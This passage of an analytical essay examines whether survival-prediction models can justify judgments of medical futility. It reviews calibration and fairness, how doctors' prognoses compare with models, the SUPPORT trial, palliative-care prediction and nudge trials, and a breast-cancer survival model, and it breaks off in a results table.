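A model can be calibrated for a hospital's patients as a whole but wrong for every group within it. Suppose it gives 2,000 patients a 1% chance of survival, and 20 of them live, as predicted. If the patients fall into two groups of 1,000, with 2 survivors in the first and 18 in the second, the model overestimates the first group's chances and underestimates the second's. This can happen when a group has few patients in the training data, or when its patients received worse care in the past.

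Prince and colleagues note that leaving out race or sex does not reliably prevent this, because other facts can stand in for them. The only way to find out whether it happens is to check each group separately. For a group that makes up a tenth of ventilated patients, the study in the previous example would need nearly 2 million people, more than twice the number of admissions in the Dutch study.

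Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when groups have different rates of the outcome, a risk score that is calibrated within each group will have unequal errors between groups unless it predicts perfectly. Prince and colleagues cite this result as showing that some trade-off is unavoidable.

Suppose a model gives every patient either an 80% or a 20% risk of death, and doctors flag the patients at 80%. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, the predicted risks exactly match the death rates.

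| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an 80% risk (flagged) | 500, of whom 400 die | 200, of whom 160 die |
| Patients with a 20% risk (not flagged) | 500, of whom 100 die | 800, of whom 160 die |
| Overall death rate | 50% | 32% |
| Survivors wrongly flagged | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 680, or 6% |
| Deaths missed | 100 of 500, or 20% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

In both groups, 80% of flagged patients die, so a flag indicates the same risk of death. But a patient in group A who would have lived is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. To equalise these rates, the developer would have to use different cut-offs for the two groups or distort the predictions, and a flag would then indicate a different risk in each group.

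Calibration matters more for quantitative futility, because a threshold of 1% makes no sense if "1%" means different things for different patients. But with a calibrated model, the wrongly flagged survivors are concentrated in the group with more deaths. If that group dies more often because its members had poorer care before they reached hospital, the model would add to an existing injustice even though its predictions were accurate. A hospital has to decide whether it can accept that, and only perfect prediction would make the decision unnecessary.

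### Doctors' own predictions

Prince and colleagues reply to worries about bias and opacity by comparing models with doctors. Doctors' predictions are often inaccurate and can reflect unconscious bias. Doctors may also be unable to explain a judgment, or may come up with the reasons afterwards. An accurate model could therefore be an improvement even if nobody can fully explain it.

There is good evidence that doctors make many mistakes when predicting whether patients will survive. Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021), in *The simple observational critical care studies*, asked students, nurses and doctors at a Dutch hospital whether each new intensive-care patient would leave hospital alive. The AUC was 0.68 for doctors, 0.62 for nurses and 0.61 for students. The doctors were somewhat too optimistic. They predicted death for 17% of patients, while 22% of all patients in the study died.

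Those figures compare the doctors unfairly with the models, which scored better. The doctors had at most three hours with the patient, while Chan and colleagues' model had a week of data. The doctors could also answer only yes or no. A model can put one patient at 60% and another at 90%, and its AUC is higher if that order is right. A doctor who answers "no" for both gets no credit for knowing which patient is sicker.

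In *Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*, a Belgian study of surgical patients, Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022) asked nurses and doctors for the probability of survival instead. The doctors' estimates had an AUC of 0.90 for deaths in intensive care, as good as the best models. But the study had only 162 patients, about 20 of whom died in intensive care, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.98.

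The most important figure for futility is how often doctors are wrong when they predict death. In *Physicians' ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients* (Ramos, Dias and Forte, 2018), a Brazilian study of patients referred to intensive care, doctors expected 54 patients to die, and 51 did. That is an error rate of 5.6%, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Intensive-care beds were scarce, so some of the 51 may have died partly because they did not get one. More expert doctors did not predict better.

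Doctors also change their minds and disagree with one another. PulmCCM's *It's official -- Someone's being too negative* describes a study in Chicago that asked the senior doctor, two doctors in training and the nurse every day whether each patient would survive. Of the 433 patients who survived, 99 (23%) had at least one prediction of death. With more than 6,000 predictions, there were many chances for someone to be wrong once, but a family that spoke to that person on that day would have heard that the patient was going to die.

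So Prince and colleagues are right that a model should not have to meet a standard of accuracy or openness that doctors fail. A model's errors are also easier to study, since researchers can run it on thousands of old cases and compare its results between groups. But its biases can reach every hospital that uses it, and some will come from the decisions of the doctors it was meant to improve on. Outperforming doctors is not enough to justify refusing treatment. If doctors are wrong about 6 of every 100 patients they expect to die, a model that is wrong about 3 is better but still fails a 1% standard.

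Choosing between the model and the staff may be unnecessary. Cox and colleagues cite an American study of 303 patients in which adding doctors' and nurses' predictions to an existing model made it better at distinguishing patients who would live from those who would die. Staff at the bedside evidently notice things that the records leave out. In the Dutch study, the chance of death also rose with the number of people who predicted it. Disagreement between the model and the staff could therefore be a sign that a prognosis is less certain than either suggests. This would help only if doctors take account of such predictions, which the SUPPORT trial in the United States tested.

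## The SUPPORT trial: giving doctors survival estimates

In 1989 researchers in the United States began the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT). Moskowitz and Nelson explain in *The Best Laid Plans* (1995) that the researchers wanted to find out what people had to fear about dying in an American hospital, then design and test a remedy. Part of the remedy was to give doctors a calculated estimate of each patient's chance of survival. If doctors were making poor decisions about life support because they lacked good prognoses, the estimates should have changed those decisions.

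### What the doctors received

The study enrolled 9,105 adults from five teaching hospitals who had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses. The researchers looked for patients with roughly a 50% chance of dying within six months, and 47% died in that time. For the first two years, they observed 4,301 patients without intervening. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid CPR. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care.

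Knaus, Harrell and colleagues built the model from the same 4,301 patients (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995). Its inputs were diagnosis, age, days already spent in hospital, presence of cancer, neurological function, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. Its AUC for survival to six months was 0.79 in those patients and 0.78 in 4,028 later patients from the same five hospitals. The team also interviewed the patients' own doctors on the third day, and the doctors ranked patients by their chance of survival as well as the model did. The model's probabilities were slightly better calibrated than the doctors', and combining the two raised the AUC to 0.82.

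The trial ran for another two years and enrolled 4,804 patients. The researchers randomised whole specialty groups of doctors along with their patients, assigning 2,652 patients to the intervention and 2,152 to usual care. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated chance of being alive on each day up to six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and a forecast of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to find out what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes, encourage pain control and help everyone plan ahead.

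Connors and colleagues had chosen five outcomes in advance, and none clearly improved. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Intervention compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when doctors wrote them) | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors knew that the patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
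| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

The confidence intervals make a large effect on treatment unlikely. At best, the intervention reduced days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma by 13%, and the use of resources by 1%. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes may have improved somewhat. But 40% of patients in the intervention group discussed CPR preferences, compared with 37% of the others, so the nurses prompted few additional conversations.

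The doctors received the estimates and the nurse's help together, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the estimates. But a substantial benefit from the estimates would have shown up in the results unless the nurse's help had cancelled it out, which is hard to believe.

### Why nothing changed

Critics offered many explanations for the intervention's failure. In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted them into eleven kinds and examined the first ten. These included claims that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, that it presented the information badly, that it needed more time, and that usual care was not so bad. Lynn and colleagues concluded that none of the ten was enough to explain the failure. Some of these researchers had helped to run the trial, so they had a reason to defend how it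 was carried out.

Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, call the implementation vigorous and complete. Their figures mostly support this for prognoses, which reached the medical team on time on the third day in 83% of cases, but are much weaker for patients' wishes. In the first week, the patient's own preferences were unavailable in 56% of cases, and only 39% of the remaining reports arrived on time. Only about 17% of teams therefore had the patient's own view on time, so a doctor could easily have had the prognosis without knowing what the patient wanted. Reports of what surrogates said arrived on time more often, at 72%.

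The eleventh explanation was that the trial's premise was wrong. Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000), in *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, suggest that habits of practice and social expectations may shape a patient's care more than individual decisions do. Other SUPPORT data fit this explanation. *Communication and decision making in seriously ill patients*, a review, reports that apart from the patient's prognosis and preferences, the patient's age, the doctor's specialty and the hospital's location strongly influenced whether doctors wrote a do-not-resuscitate order. If two hospitals treat patients with the same prognosis differently, a more accurate prognosis would not remove that difference. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after the trial had failed, and the trial did not test it.

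Alternatively, doctors may have learned very little from the estimates. The model ranked patients no better than they did, and the study had selected people whose chances of survival were near 50%. A doctor who believes a patient has a 55% chance and learns that the model's estimate is 50% has no reason to do anything differently. If so, SUPPORT tested whether confirming doctors' estimates changes care, and a much better model might still change it.

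Patients may have lacked information that their doctors had. According to a commentary on CancerNetwork, SUPPORT's doctors were on average quite accurate, while patients with cancer generally overestimated their survival. Patients who acknowledged even a 10% chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care. This could be because people who already want comfort care find a bad prognosis easier to accept. But if the prognosis was not getting from doctors to patients, giving doctors a more accurate estimate would not solve that problem.

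### Stopping at 1%

Researchers also used SUPPORT's records to estimate what a strict futility rule would have done. In *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines*, Teno, Murphy and colleagues (1994) took the 4,301 patients from the first two years and supposed that, on the third day, doctors had withheld or withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from everyone whose estimated chance of surviving two months was 1% or less. They then counted the hospital days the rule would have avoided.

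The rule would have applied to 115 patients, or 2.7%. Almost 86% of them died within five days of the estimate, and all but one within six months. The rule would have saved 199 of their 1,688 hospital days, about 12%, and $1.2 million of their $8.8 million in hospital charges. Joanne Lynn, one of the investigators, told CancerNetwork that such guidelines would save "few dollars and not much suffering".

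The savings were small partly because doctors were limiting treatment for most of these patients anyway. They had written do-not-resuscitate orders for 61 of the 115 before the estimate fell this low, and wrote 18 more within five days. They withdrew a ventilator from 35.

This also weakens the evidence that the predictions were right, because some of the deaths followed limits on treatment. Knaus and colleagues also appear to have built the model on the same 4,301 patients, which would make it look more accurate than it would be on new patients. And even if only one of the 115 was alive after two months, the true survival rate could be as high as 4%, with 95% confidence.

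Nearly three-quarters of the saved days came from 12 patients, at about 12 days each. The other 103 would have lost about half a day each. Six of the 12 were under 51, and one lived for ten months. Patients who live longer use more days, so one in 12 is not a fair estimate of the group's chances beforehand of living that long. But the rule would have made the most difference to relatively young patients, including the one who would have lost the most time.

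In *The low frequency of futility in an adult intensive care unit setting*, Halevy, Neal and Brody (1996) counted cases of futile care. They followed 129 consecutive patients in a Houston intensive care unit for six weeks in 1993 and applied three definitions of futility.

| Definition | Bed-days | Share of all bed-days |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death above 90% (APACHE II) | 2 | 0.3% |
| Coma after oxygen loss, with a poor prognosis | 22 | 3.6% |
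| One of five diseases that rule out long-term survival | 101 | 16.4% |

Only the last definition covers much care, and it includes people who could live for many months. The study was small, but it is striking that the definition in the first row covers little care even though its threshold is ten times looser than 1%.

Doctors judge care futile far more often than this. CTSNet's *The Frequency and Cost of Treatment Perceived to Be Futile* summarises a survey of specialists in five intensive care units, who thought that 19% of 1,136 patients were receiving futile or probably futile care. Of the patients whose care they called futile, 85% died within six months. If the doctors meant that these patients had almost no chance of survival, they were wrong about 15% of them, and an accurate model's estimates would have contradicted their judgement. But they may well have been judging qualitative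 futility instead.

The man of 74 would probably not have met Teno and colleagues' criterion either. *Decision-Making and Outcomes of Prolonged ICU Stays in Seriously Ill Patients* (2000) describes 1,494 SUPPORT patients who, like him, spent at least two weeks in intensive care. Only 20% ever had an estimated chance of six-month survival below 10%. The average estimate barely changed, from 46% on day three to 47% on day 14, and 45% of the patients were alive after six months.

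### How many more patients could a better model find?

The count may be low because few patients are hopeless or because the model cannot identify them. The bell-curve calculation used for the Taichung patients gives a rough idea of what a more accurate model would add. With an AUC of 0.79 and a 47% death rate, the curves alone would put fewer than one of the 4,301 patients below a 1% chance of surviving six months. Teno and colleagues found 115 below a 1% chance of surviving two months, so hospitals evidently have a group of plainly dying patients whom the curves miss. To allow for this group, the calculation can assume that any reasonable model finds those 115 and that the scores of the other 4,186 follow the curves.

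| AUC among the other patients | Patients below 1% | Share of all 4,301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 115 | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | about 125 | 2.9% |
| 0.90 | about 195 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | about 470 | 11% |

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curves, so only their rough size matters. Raising the AUC to 0.90 would add about 80 patients, or 2 in every 100. These patients would matter out of proportion to their number, because they would be less obviously dying than most of the 115 and doctors would be less likely to have already limited their treatment.

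Prince and colleagues expect machine learning to personalise predictions far more than conventional models do, but newer methods have not produced a large improvement on SUPPORT's data. *ADHAM* (Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods at three time points, and the best AUC was 0.672. At the latest time point, the best method reached 0.668 and a standard statistical model from 1972 reached 0.649, though the gap was wider at the earliest. These scores may not be directly comparable with the 0.79 from 1995, because the inputs and time points may differ.

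*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on 49 datasets, including SUPPORT's. How well a model ranked patients depended mostly on the dataset, so the algorithm may not be the main limit on ranking. Calibration depended much more than ranking did on the method and how it was tuned. Choosing a model's settings by a version of the Brier score, instead of by how well it ranked patients, often improved calibration with almost no loss in ranking. That is useful for anyone who wants to rely on a predicted 1% chance of survival, although the benchmark did not test calibration at that extreme.

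A very strict futility cut-off can miss most of the patients who die. In *The Aachen ACLF ICU score predicts ICU mortality in critically ill patients*, which presents a recent score for patients with liver failure, all nine patients above the proposed cut-off died, but they made up only 7.3% of the 124 deaths. Nine deaths among nine patients are compatible with a true survival rate of up to 28%, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the outcomes. An older cut-off identified 29 of the deaths but also flagged four patients who survived.

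### Was accuracy the obstacle?

Inaccurate prediction was not the obstacle for most of Teno and colleagues' 115 patients, because their doctors had already acted. It is an obstacle for patients in the middle of the range, since nobody can apply a 1% threshold to them without much better predictions. But SUPPORT gives no reason to assume that doctors would act on such predictions. Pollack noted in *Prognostication Scores* that intensive-care scores with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.96 had not won general acceptance for decisions about individual patients, and inferred that doctors want near-perfect predictions.

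No trial since 2020 appears to have given intensive-care doctors a model's survival estimates to settle questions of futility, and nobody seems to have repeated the 1994 simulation with a newer model. The closest trial, *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,500 hospital stays by seriously ill patients who had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. The electronic record had one prompt for doctors to write down how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months, and another for them to say whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why not.

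Neither prompt shortened hospital stays or changed the death rate, and the prognosis prompt by itself had no detectable effect on any of the 22 secondary outcomes. With the comfort-care prompt, comfort-care orders came after 3.6 days instead of 4.5, and 10.9% of patients went to hospice, compared with 7.3% under usual care. With so many outcomes and three groups to compare with usual care, chance alone could produce a few such differences. The doctors made the prognoses themselves, so the trial tested whether recording a prognosis changes care, not whether a more accurate prognosis would.

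Changing the procedure may do more than supplying estimates. *Time-limited trials may decrease the length of stay of critically ill patients* (Engeland and Pratte, 2021) summarises a study in which doctors and families agreed to try intensive treatment for a limited period and then reconsider. Stays in intensive care became shorter and hospital mortality did not change. For the man of 74, doctors could start dialysis and agree with his daughter on a day to review it, without anyone having to prove that his chance is below 1%. Machine-learning predictions have meanwhile been used to prompt doctors to talk with patients about end-of-life care.

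## Palliative care: predicting survival in order to offer care

Palliative care relieves the pain and distress of people with serious illnesses and helps them and their families plan ahead. Patients can have it alongside treatment for the disease. Prince and colleagues cite a survival model from a palliative-care ward to support their case for machine learning. But most researchers who predict death in this field want to find patients whom doctors should offer palliative care sooner. They can accept far more errors for that purpose than anyone could in a judgment of futility.

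### Sixty-six patients in Taipei

Huang, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Prediction Model for Patient Survival Outcomes in Palliative Care*, studied patients with terminal cancer on the hospice ward of a Taipei hospital between December 2019 and June 2022. All had agreed to hospice care and a do-not-resuscitate order. The team left out anyone who already showed signs of dying within a day. They recruited 78 patients and excluded 12 from the analysis, mostly because their recordings were incomplete, leaving 66.

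Each patient wore a seven-gram wrist sensor that recorded the amount, angle and spin of hand movements every second. The team fed the first 48 hours of recordings into a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which learns how the parts of a sequence relate to one another. They added clinical facts such as the reason for admission and the use of opioids and sedatives. The model was trained to predict whether each patient died on the ward (31 did) or left it in stable condition (35 did).

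So the model predicted discharge rather than survival over a fixed period. The average stay was under 12 days, and a patient who went home and died there a week later would count as a success. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting survival to, for example, 15 or 30 days would be more useful.

The model was right about 61 of the 66 patients, or 92.4%, but with so few patients its true accuracy could be between 83% and 97%. The paper's percentages imply that it predicted 32 deaths and that 3 of those patients went home, an error rate of 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). A version that used only data from the first 24 hours was also right about 61 patients, but it predicted 28 deaths and was wrong about one. A difference of two patients therefore lowered the error rate among predicted deaths, which matters most for futility, from 9.4% to 3.6%.

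The team tested the model on each patient in turn after training it on all the others, which is a sensible way to use a small dataset. But they compared four kinds of network and several training settings on the same 66 patients, and choosing the best of many results tends to exaggerate how well a model performs. They did not test the model at another hospital.

Some of the accuracy may also come from information that a doctor would not yet have after 48 hours. The paper reports sedative use as a share of the patient's whole stay, and if the model received it in that form, its input included information from later days. The team padded short recordings with zeros, so when a patient died on the first or second day, the model may have detected where the movement stopped. Sedatives also reduce movement, so if doctors sedated the patients they expected to die, the sensor data partly reflected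 those expectations.

The transformer's gain over a much simpler method is small. On the Karnofsky scale, a doctor rates from 0 to 100 how well a patient manages daily activities. That rating alone correctly classified 55 of the 66 patients and had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the transformer, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper reports an accuracy of only 65% for a second traditional score, the Palliative Prognostic Index, but that figure comes from dividing 43 correct predictions by all 66 patients. The results table accounts for only 56 patients on that score, which makes its accuracy 77%.

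A prediction like this could help a family decide whether to prepare a bed at home or call relatives back from abroad. It is almost no help in deciding whether to withhold life-sustaining treatment, because these patients had already agreed to forgo resuscitation and the model's training data didn't show what more aggressive treatment would have done for them.

### Death as a stand-in for need

An older model from Stanford predicted death for a different purpose. In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) aimed to find patients whose doctors had not referred them to palliative care, whether from over-optimism, lack of time or the habit of continuing treatment. Palliative teams had too few staff to read every patient's chart. The team used death as a stand-in for needing palliative care because the criteria for that need are hard to state explicitly.

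The researchers chose the time window to suit the palliative team. A patient counted as a positive case if death came 3 to 12 months after the prediction, and as a negative case if they lived at least another 12 months. A prediction made less than three months before death was too late, because palliative care takes time to set up. Deaths more than 12 months away were hard to predict, and the team's limited time was better used on people with more immediate needs.

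This makes sense for planning referrals, but it leaves gaps that would matter in a dispute about futility. The test included no patients within three months of death, although those are the patients whose treatment families and doctors argue about. The team also picked each prediction date knowing whether and when the patient had died, which a hospital can't do for current patients. The model's accuracy in daily use could therefore differ from its accuracy in the test.

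The network used 13,654 facts about each patient, mostly counts of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits over the previous year. Its AUC was 0.93 overall and 0.87 for patients in hospital. At a high cut-off, where 90% of flagged patients died within the window, the model identified 34% of the patients who died. In the test group of 22,134 people, it would have flagged about 546 of the 1,606 who died, plus about 61 who lived. A small palliative team would get a short, mostly correct list, but the list would leave out about two-thirds of the patients who were going to die.

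Palliative specialists reviewed the charts of 50 randomly chosen patients above the cut-off and judged every one suitable for referral, including those who lived more than a year. One patient whose death the model wrongly predicted had rectal cancer that had spread to the liver, so flagging this patient for palliative care was hardly a mistake. The specialists do not seem to have reviewed the charts of unflagged patients, so it is unclear how many of them they would also have found suitable. Predicting death can also miss people who need palliative care, since someone may live for years in severe pain. The 2024 editorial *Use of machine learning to optimize referral for early palliative care* raises the question in its subtitle of whether prognostic predictions are enough.

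Other programmes set their cut-offs to match staff capacity, or accept many false alarms. In *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, the protocol for a trial in primary care, specialists review the 40 patients with the highest scores each week and decide whom to refer. The review *Screening Tools for the Early Identification of Palliative Care Needs* includes a Spanish study that tested the NECPAL checklist on 1,057 patients. The checklist flagged 91% of those who died within a year, but only about a third of the people it flagged died in that time.

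### What the prompts changed

Researchers have used randomised trials to test whether acting on such predictions changes care. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a programme at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics that aimed to get doctors to hold more "serious illness conversations". These conversations follow a guide and cover what patients understand about their prognosis and what matters most to them. The clinics began the programme at different, randomly chosen times, so the team could compare periods with and without it.

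A machine-learning model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, doctors received an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week, chosen for having the highest predicted risks of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, doctors who had not opted out also got a text message reminder.

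In the first 16 weeks, the share of flagged patients' visits that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics to 40 weeks in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* and found that most of the increase had lasted. By then the trial covered 20,506 patients.

In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) went further and made referral the default. Their trial randomised 15 clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung cancer or certain cancers of the digestive system. The algorithm added up points for risk factors from national guidelines and used no machine learning. If the doctor did not object within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a palliative-care visit.

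| Outcome | Without the programme | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania: flagged patients' visits with a recorded conversation (40 weeks) | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Pennsylvania: patients who died after having a conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Pennsylvania: cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Tennessee: palliative-care visit within 12 weeks | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Tennessee: cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 16.1% | 6.5% |
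| Tennessee: died within 24 weeks | 32.7% | 31.1% |

The effects on conversations and visits are large and convincing, but the evidence on chemotherapy and other cancer drugs near death is weaker. In Pennsylvania, the odds ratio was 0.70 in the raw figures and 0.25 after the team adjusted for clinic and time period, so much of the apparent effect depends on the adjustment. Among the flagged patients, whom the text messages were about, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted result was compatible with no effect. In Tennessee, the comparison is based on only 6 of 92 patients and 14 of 87.

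Manz and colleagues did not compare survival between the two periods. Parikh and colleagues found no difference in survival, but their figures are compatible with anything from about 9 percentage points fewer deaths to 6 points more, even before allowing for differences between clinics. Neither programme clearly changed how patients used hospice care. The Tennessee patients reported no better quality of life, although only about half of those surveyed completed the questionnaires at 24 weeks.

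Later, larger reviews show much the same pattern. According to *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access*, a report on a 2026 review by Hou and colleagues, alerts had stronger effects on consultations and written care plans than on hospice use or intensive-care admissions. Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, found 15 studies of AI in actual or simulated use, only two of which measured quality of life directly. In one hospital trial, however, an AI tool reduced hospitalisations as well as increasing consultations, according to CAPC's *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*.

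These doctors changed their practice, unlike the doctors in SUPPORT. One likely reason is that they were prompted to take one specific action on a specific day. It is less clear how much the prediction contributed. Manz and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the programme's parts, and recorded conversations also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits among patients whom the model had not flagged. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Parikh says a few enthusiastic doctors accounted for most of the increase.

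Two further trials suggest that the design of the prompt matters. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, which covered 4,450 patients at high predicted risk, prompting both doctors and patients brought only a marginal improvement over an active comparison programme. HealthDay's *Patient, Clinician-Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) reports on a 2026 trial that selected people about to start a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, without using a mortality score, and found that prompting both clinicians and patients increased conversations. If the planned treatment is enough to identify the right patients, a hospital may not need a sophisticated model for this purpose.

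### The same errors in a decision to refuse

In the Pennsylvania trial, the model flagged 2,261 patients as high-risk, and 1,466 of them were still alive when the trial ended. About two-thirds of the flags were wrong as predictions of death. That error rate is tolerable for a programme that offers conversations. The table shows what the three models' errors would mean if a hospital used their flags to refuse treatment.

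| Model | Flagged | Died | Lived | Lived, per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (by the end of the trial) | 2,261 | 795 | 1,466 | 65 |
| Stanford, high cut-off (3 to 12 months) | about 607 | about 546 | about 61 | 10 |
| Taipei, 48 hours (on the ward) | 32 | 29 | 3 | 9 |

A futility threshold of 1% would allow one survivor per 100 patients. Some of the patients who lived would have lived without further treatment, so refusing it would not have killed them all. But these models, like the one from Taichung, can't identify those patients.

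A little algebra shows why one error rate can be acceptable for offering and not for refusing. Suppose a timely conversation does an amount of good *B* for a patient who is dying, and an unnecessary one does an amount of harm *C* to a patient who is not. If the chance of death is *p*, offering the conversation does more good than harm when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A cut-off of 10% is therefore reasonable if a timely conversation does at least nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. That is plausible, since an unnecessary conversation takes perhaps half an hour and causes some distress, and may still be useful later.

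Now suppose a doctor refuses treatment to a patient whom it would save with probability *s*. Refusal spares a patient who would have died anyway an amount of suffering *G*, and costs a patient who would have lived an amount *L*. It does more good than harm only when

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sL*, or *L* / *G* < (1 − *s*) / *s*

Suppose treatment would save everyone in the table who lived. At the Stanford error rate of 10%, withholding treatment is justified only if losing a life is less than nine times as bad as putting a dying patient through treatment. At the Pennsylvania rate of 65%, losing a life would have to be less than about half as bad, which hardly anyone believes. At a rate of 1%, it would have to be less than 99 times as bad. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is, and the patient may give far more weight to losing a life than the doctor does, but the first two rates are too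 high to justify withholding most life-saving treatments.

Mistakenly flagging a patient for palliative care is also easier to correct than mistakenly withholding treatment. The Pennsylvania model updated its predictions every week, so a patient could drop off the list. In Tennessee, doctors opted out for 31 of the 296 patients, and 99 of the remaining 265 did not agree to a visit. If a patient has the conversation and lives another five years, that shows the flag was wrong. Withholding a ventilator usually leaves no such evidence, because a patient who needs one is likely to die without it, whether or not the prediction was right. Some decisions to withhold treatment, such as postponing a course of chemotherapy, can be reversed, but only if someone reconsiders while the patient is still well enough to benefit.

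### Could a prompt steer patients away from treatment?

A conversation may carry more risk than this comparison assumes. A doctor who learns that an algorithm has listed a patient as high-risk may speak more gloomily, and a frightened patient may take this as advice to give up treatment that he or she wanted. The emails in Pennsylvania also put pressure on doctors by comparing them with their colleagues. Parikh and colleagues note that some payment schemes use cancer treatment near the end of life as a performance measure, which gives clinics a financial reason to reduce it.

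In both trials, less cancer treatment near death counted as an improvement, but this was measured only among patients who died. Nobody knows in advance which two weeks will be a patient's last. If a prompt led a patient to give up a drug that would have worked, and the patient then died, the clinic's figures would look better. Only a comparison of survival could reveal such harm, and the Tennessee trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

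The reply is that patients are already steered when nobody raises the subject. Manz and colleagues cite evidence that cancer doctors fail to identify more than half of their patients who will die in the next 6 to 12 months. A patient who agrees to more chemotherapy because they wrongly believe they have years left has not made a well-informed choice either. The conversation is meant to find out what the patient wants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Machine learning-triggered reminders improve end-of-life care* notes that some people with incurable cancer put living as long as possible first. Recording that wish makes it harder for another doctor to assume the opposite.

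This reply is persuasive as long as clinics judge the programme by whether patients received the care they had asked for, which neither trial measured. The objection is much stronger if clinics judge it by how much treatment decreases, because a doctor can then succeed by talking patients out of treatment.

It is also easy to move from offering care to refusing it without noticing. *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions*, an article about hospital emergency teams, suggests that predictive models could improve conversations with patients and also reduce "potential futile escalations of care", but acknowledges that no automated tool has been validated for identifying such cases. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that patients with a short predicted survival may benefit more from palliative care, and those with a longer predicted survival from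 aggressive treatment. A prediction of survival alone does not establish who will benefit from treatment, because a patient with a poor prognosis may have the most to gain from a treatment that works, while one with an excellent prognosis may do just as well without it.

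## Breast cancer: five-year survival is not the benefit of treatment

Quantitative futility is a judgment about a treatment's benefit, which a prediction of survival does not by itself measure. Prince and colleagues cite a breast-cancer model, published by Nikhilanand Arya and Sriparna Saha in 2021, that predicts only whether a patient will live for five years. Large randomised trials have measured the benefit of chemotherapy for breast cancer, which makes it possible to see how much that benefit can differ from a patient's chance of survival.

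### 1,980 women and a five-year label

*Deviation-support based fuzzy ensemble of multi-modal deep learning classifiers* (Arya and Saha, 2023) describes the 2021 model and tests it again. The model has several versions, all trained on METABRIC, a collection of breast tumours with long follow-up. Of the 1,980 patients, 1,489 lived at least five years (label 0) and 491 did not (label 1).

The model uses three kinds of data. The clinical data include age, tumour size, the number of lymph nodes with cancer, and the treatments each patient had. Gene-expression data measure how active each gene is in the tumour, and copy-number data show which stretches of DNA the tumour has lost or duplicated. Each patient had about 24,000 gene-expression measurements and 26,000 copy-number measurements, far too many for a dataset of 1,980 patients. An algorithm therefore picked the 400 gene-expression measurements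 and 200 copy-number measurements that were most informative about survival and overlapped least with one another.

Each kind of data then goes into its own convolutional neural network, a type of program that looks for patterns in small groups of neighbouring inputs. A "gate" multiplies each pattern by a number between 0 and 1, so the network can learn to filter out unhelpful ones. In the basic version, a random forest makes the final prediction from the patterns found by all three networks. Another version first compares the patterns from each pair of networks and uses the comparison to weight them.

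Arya and Saha split the patients into ten groups, trained the models on nine and tested them on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested the models on every group. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Short-term survivors identified | Flagged patients who lived five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict long survival for everyone | 75.2% | none | (no flags) |
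| Basic version, 2021 | 77.3% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Version that compares kinds of data, 2021 | 81.9% | 58.4% | 35% |
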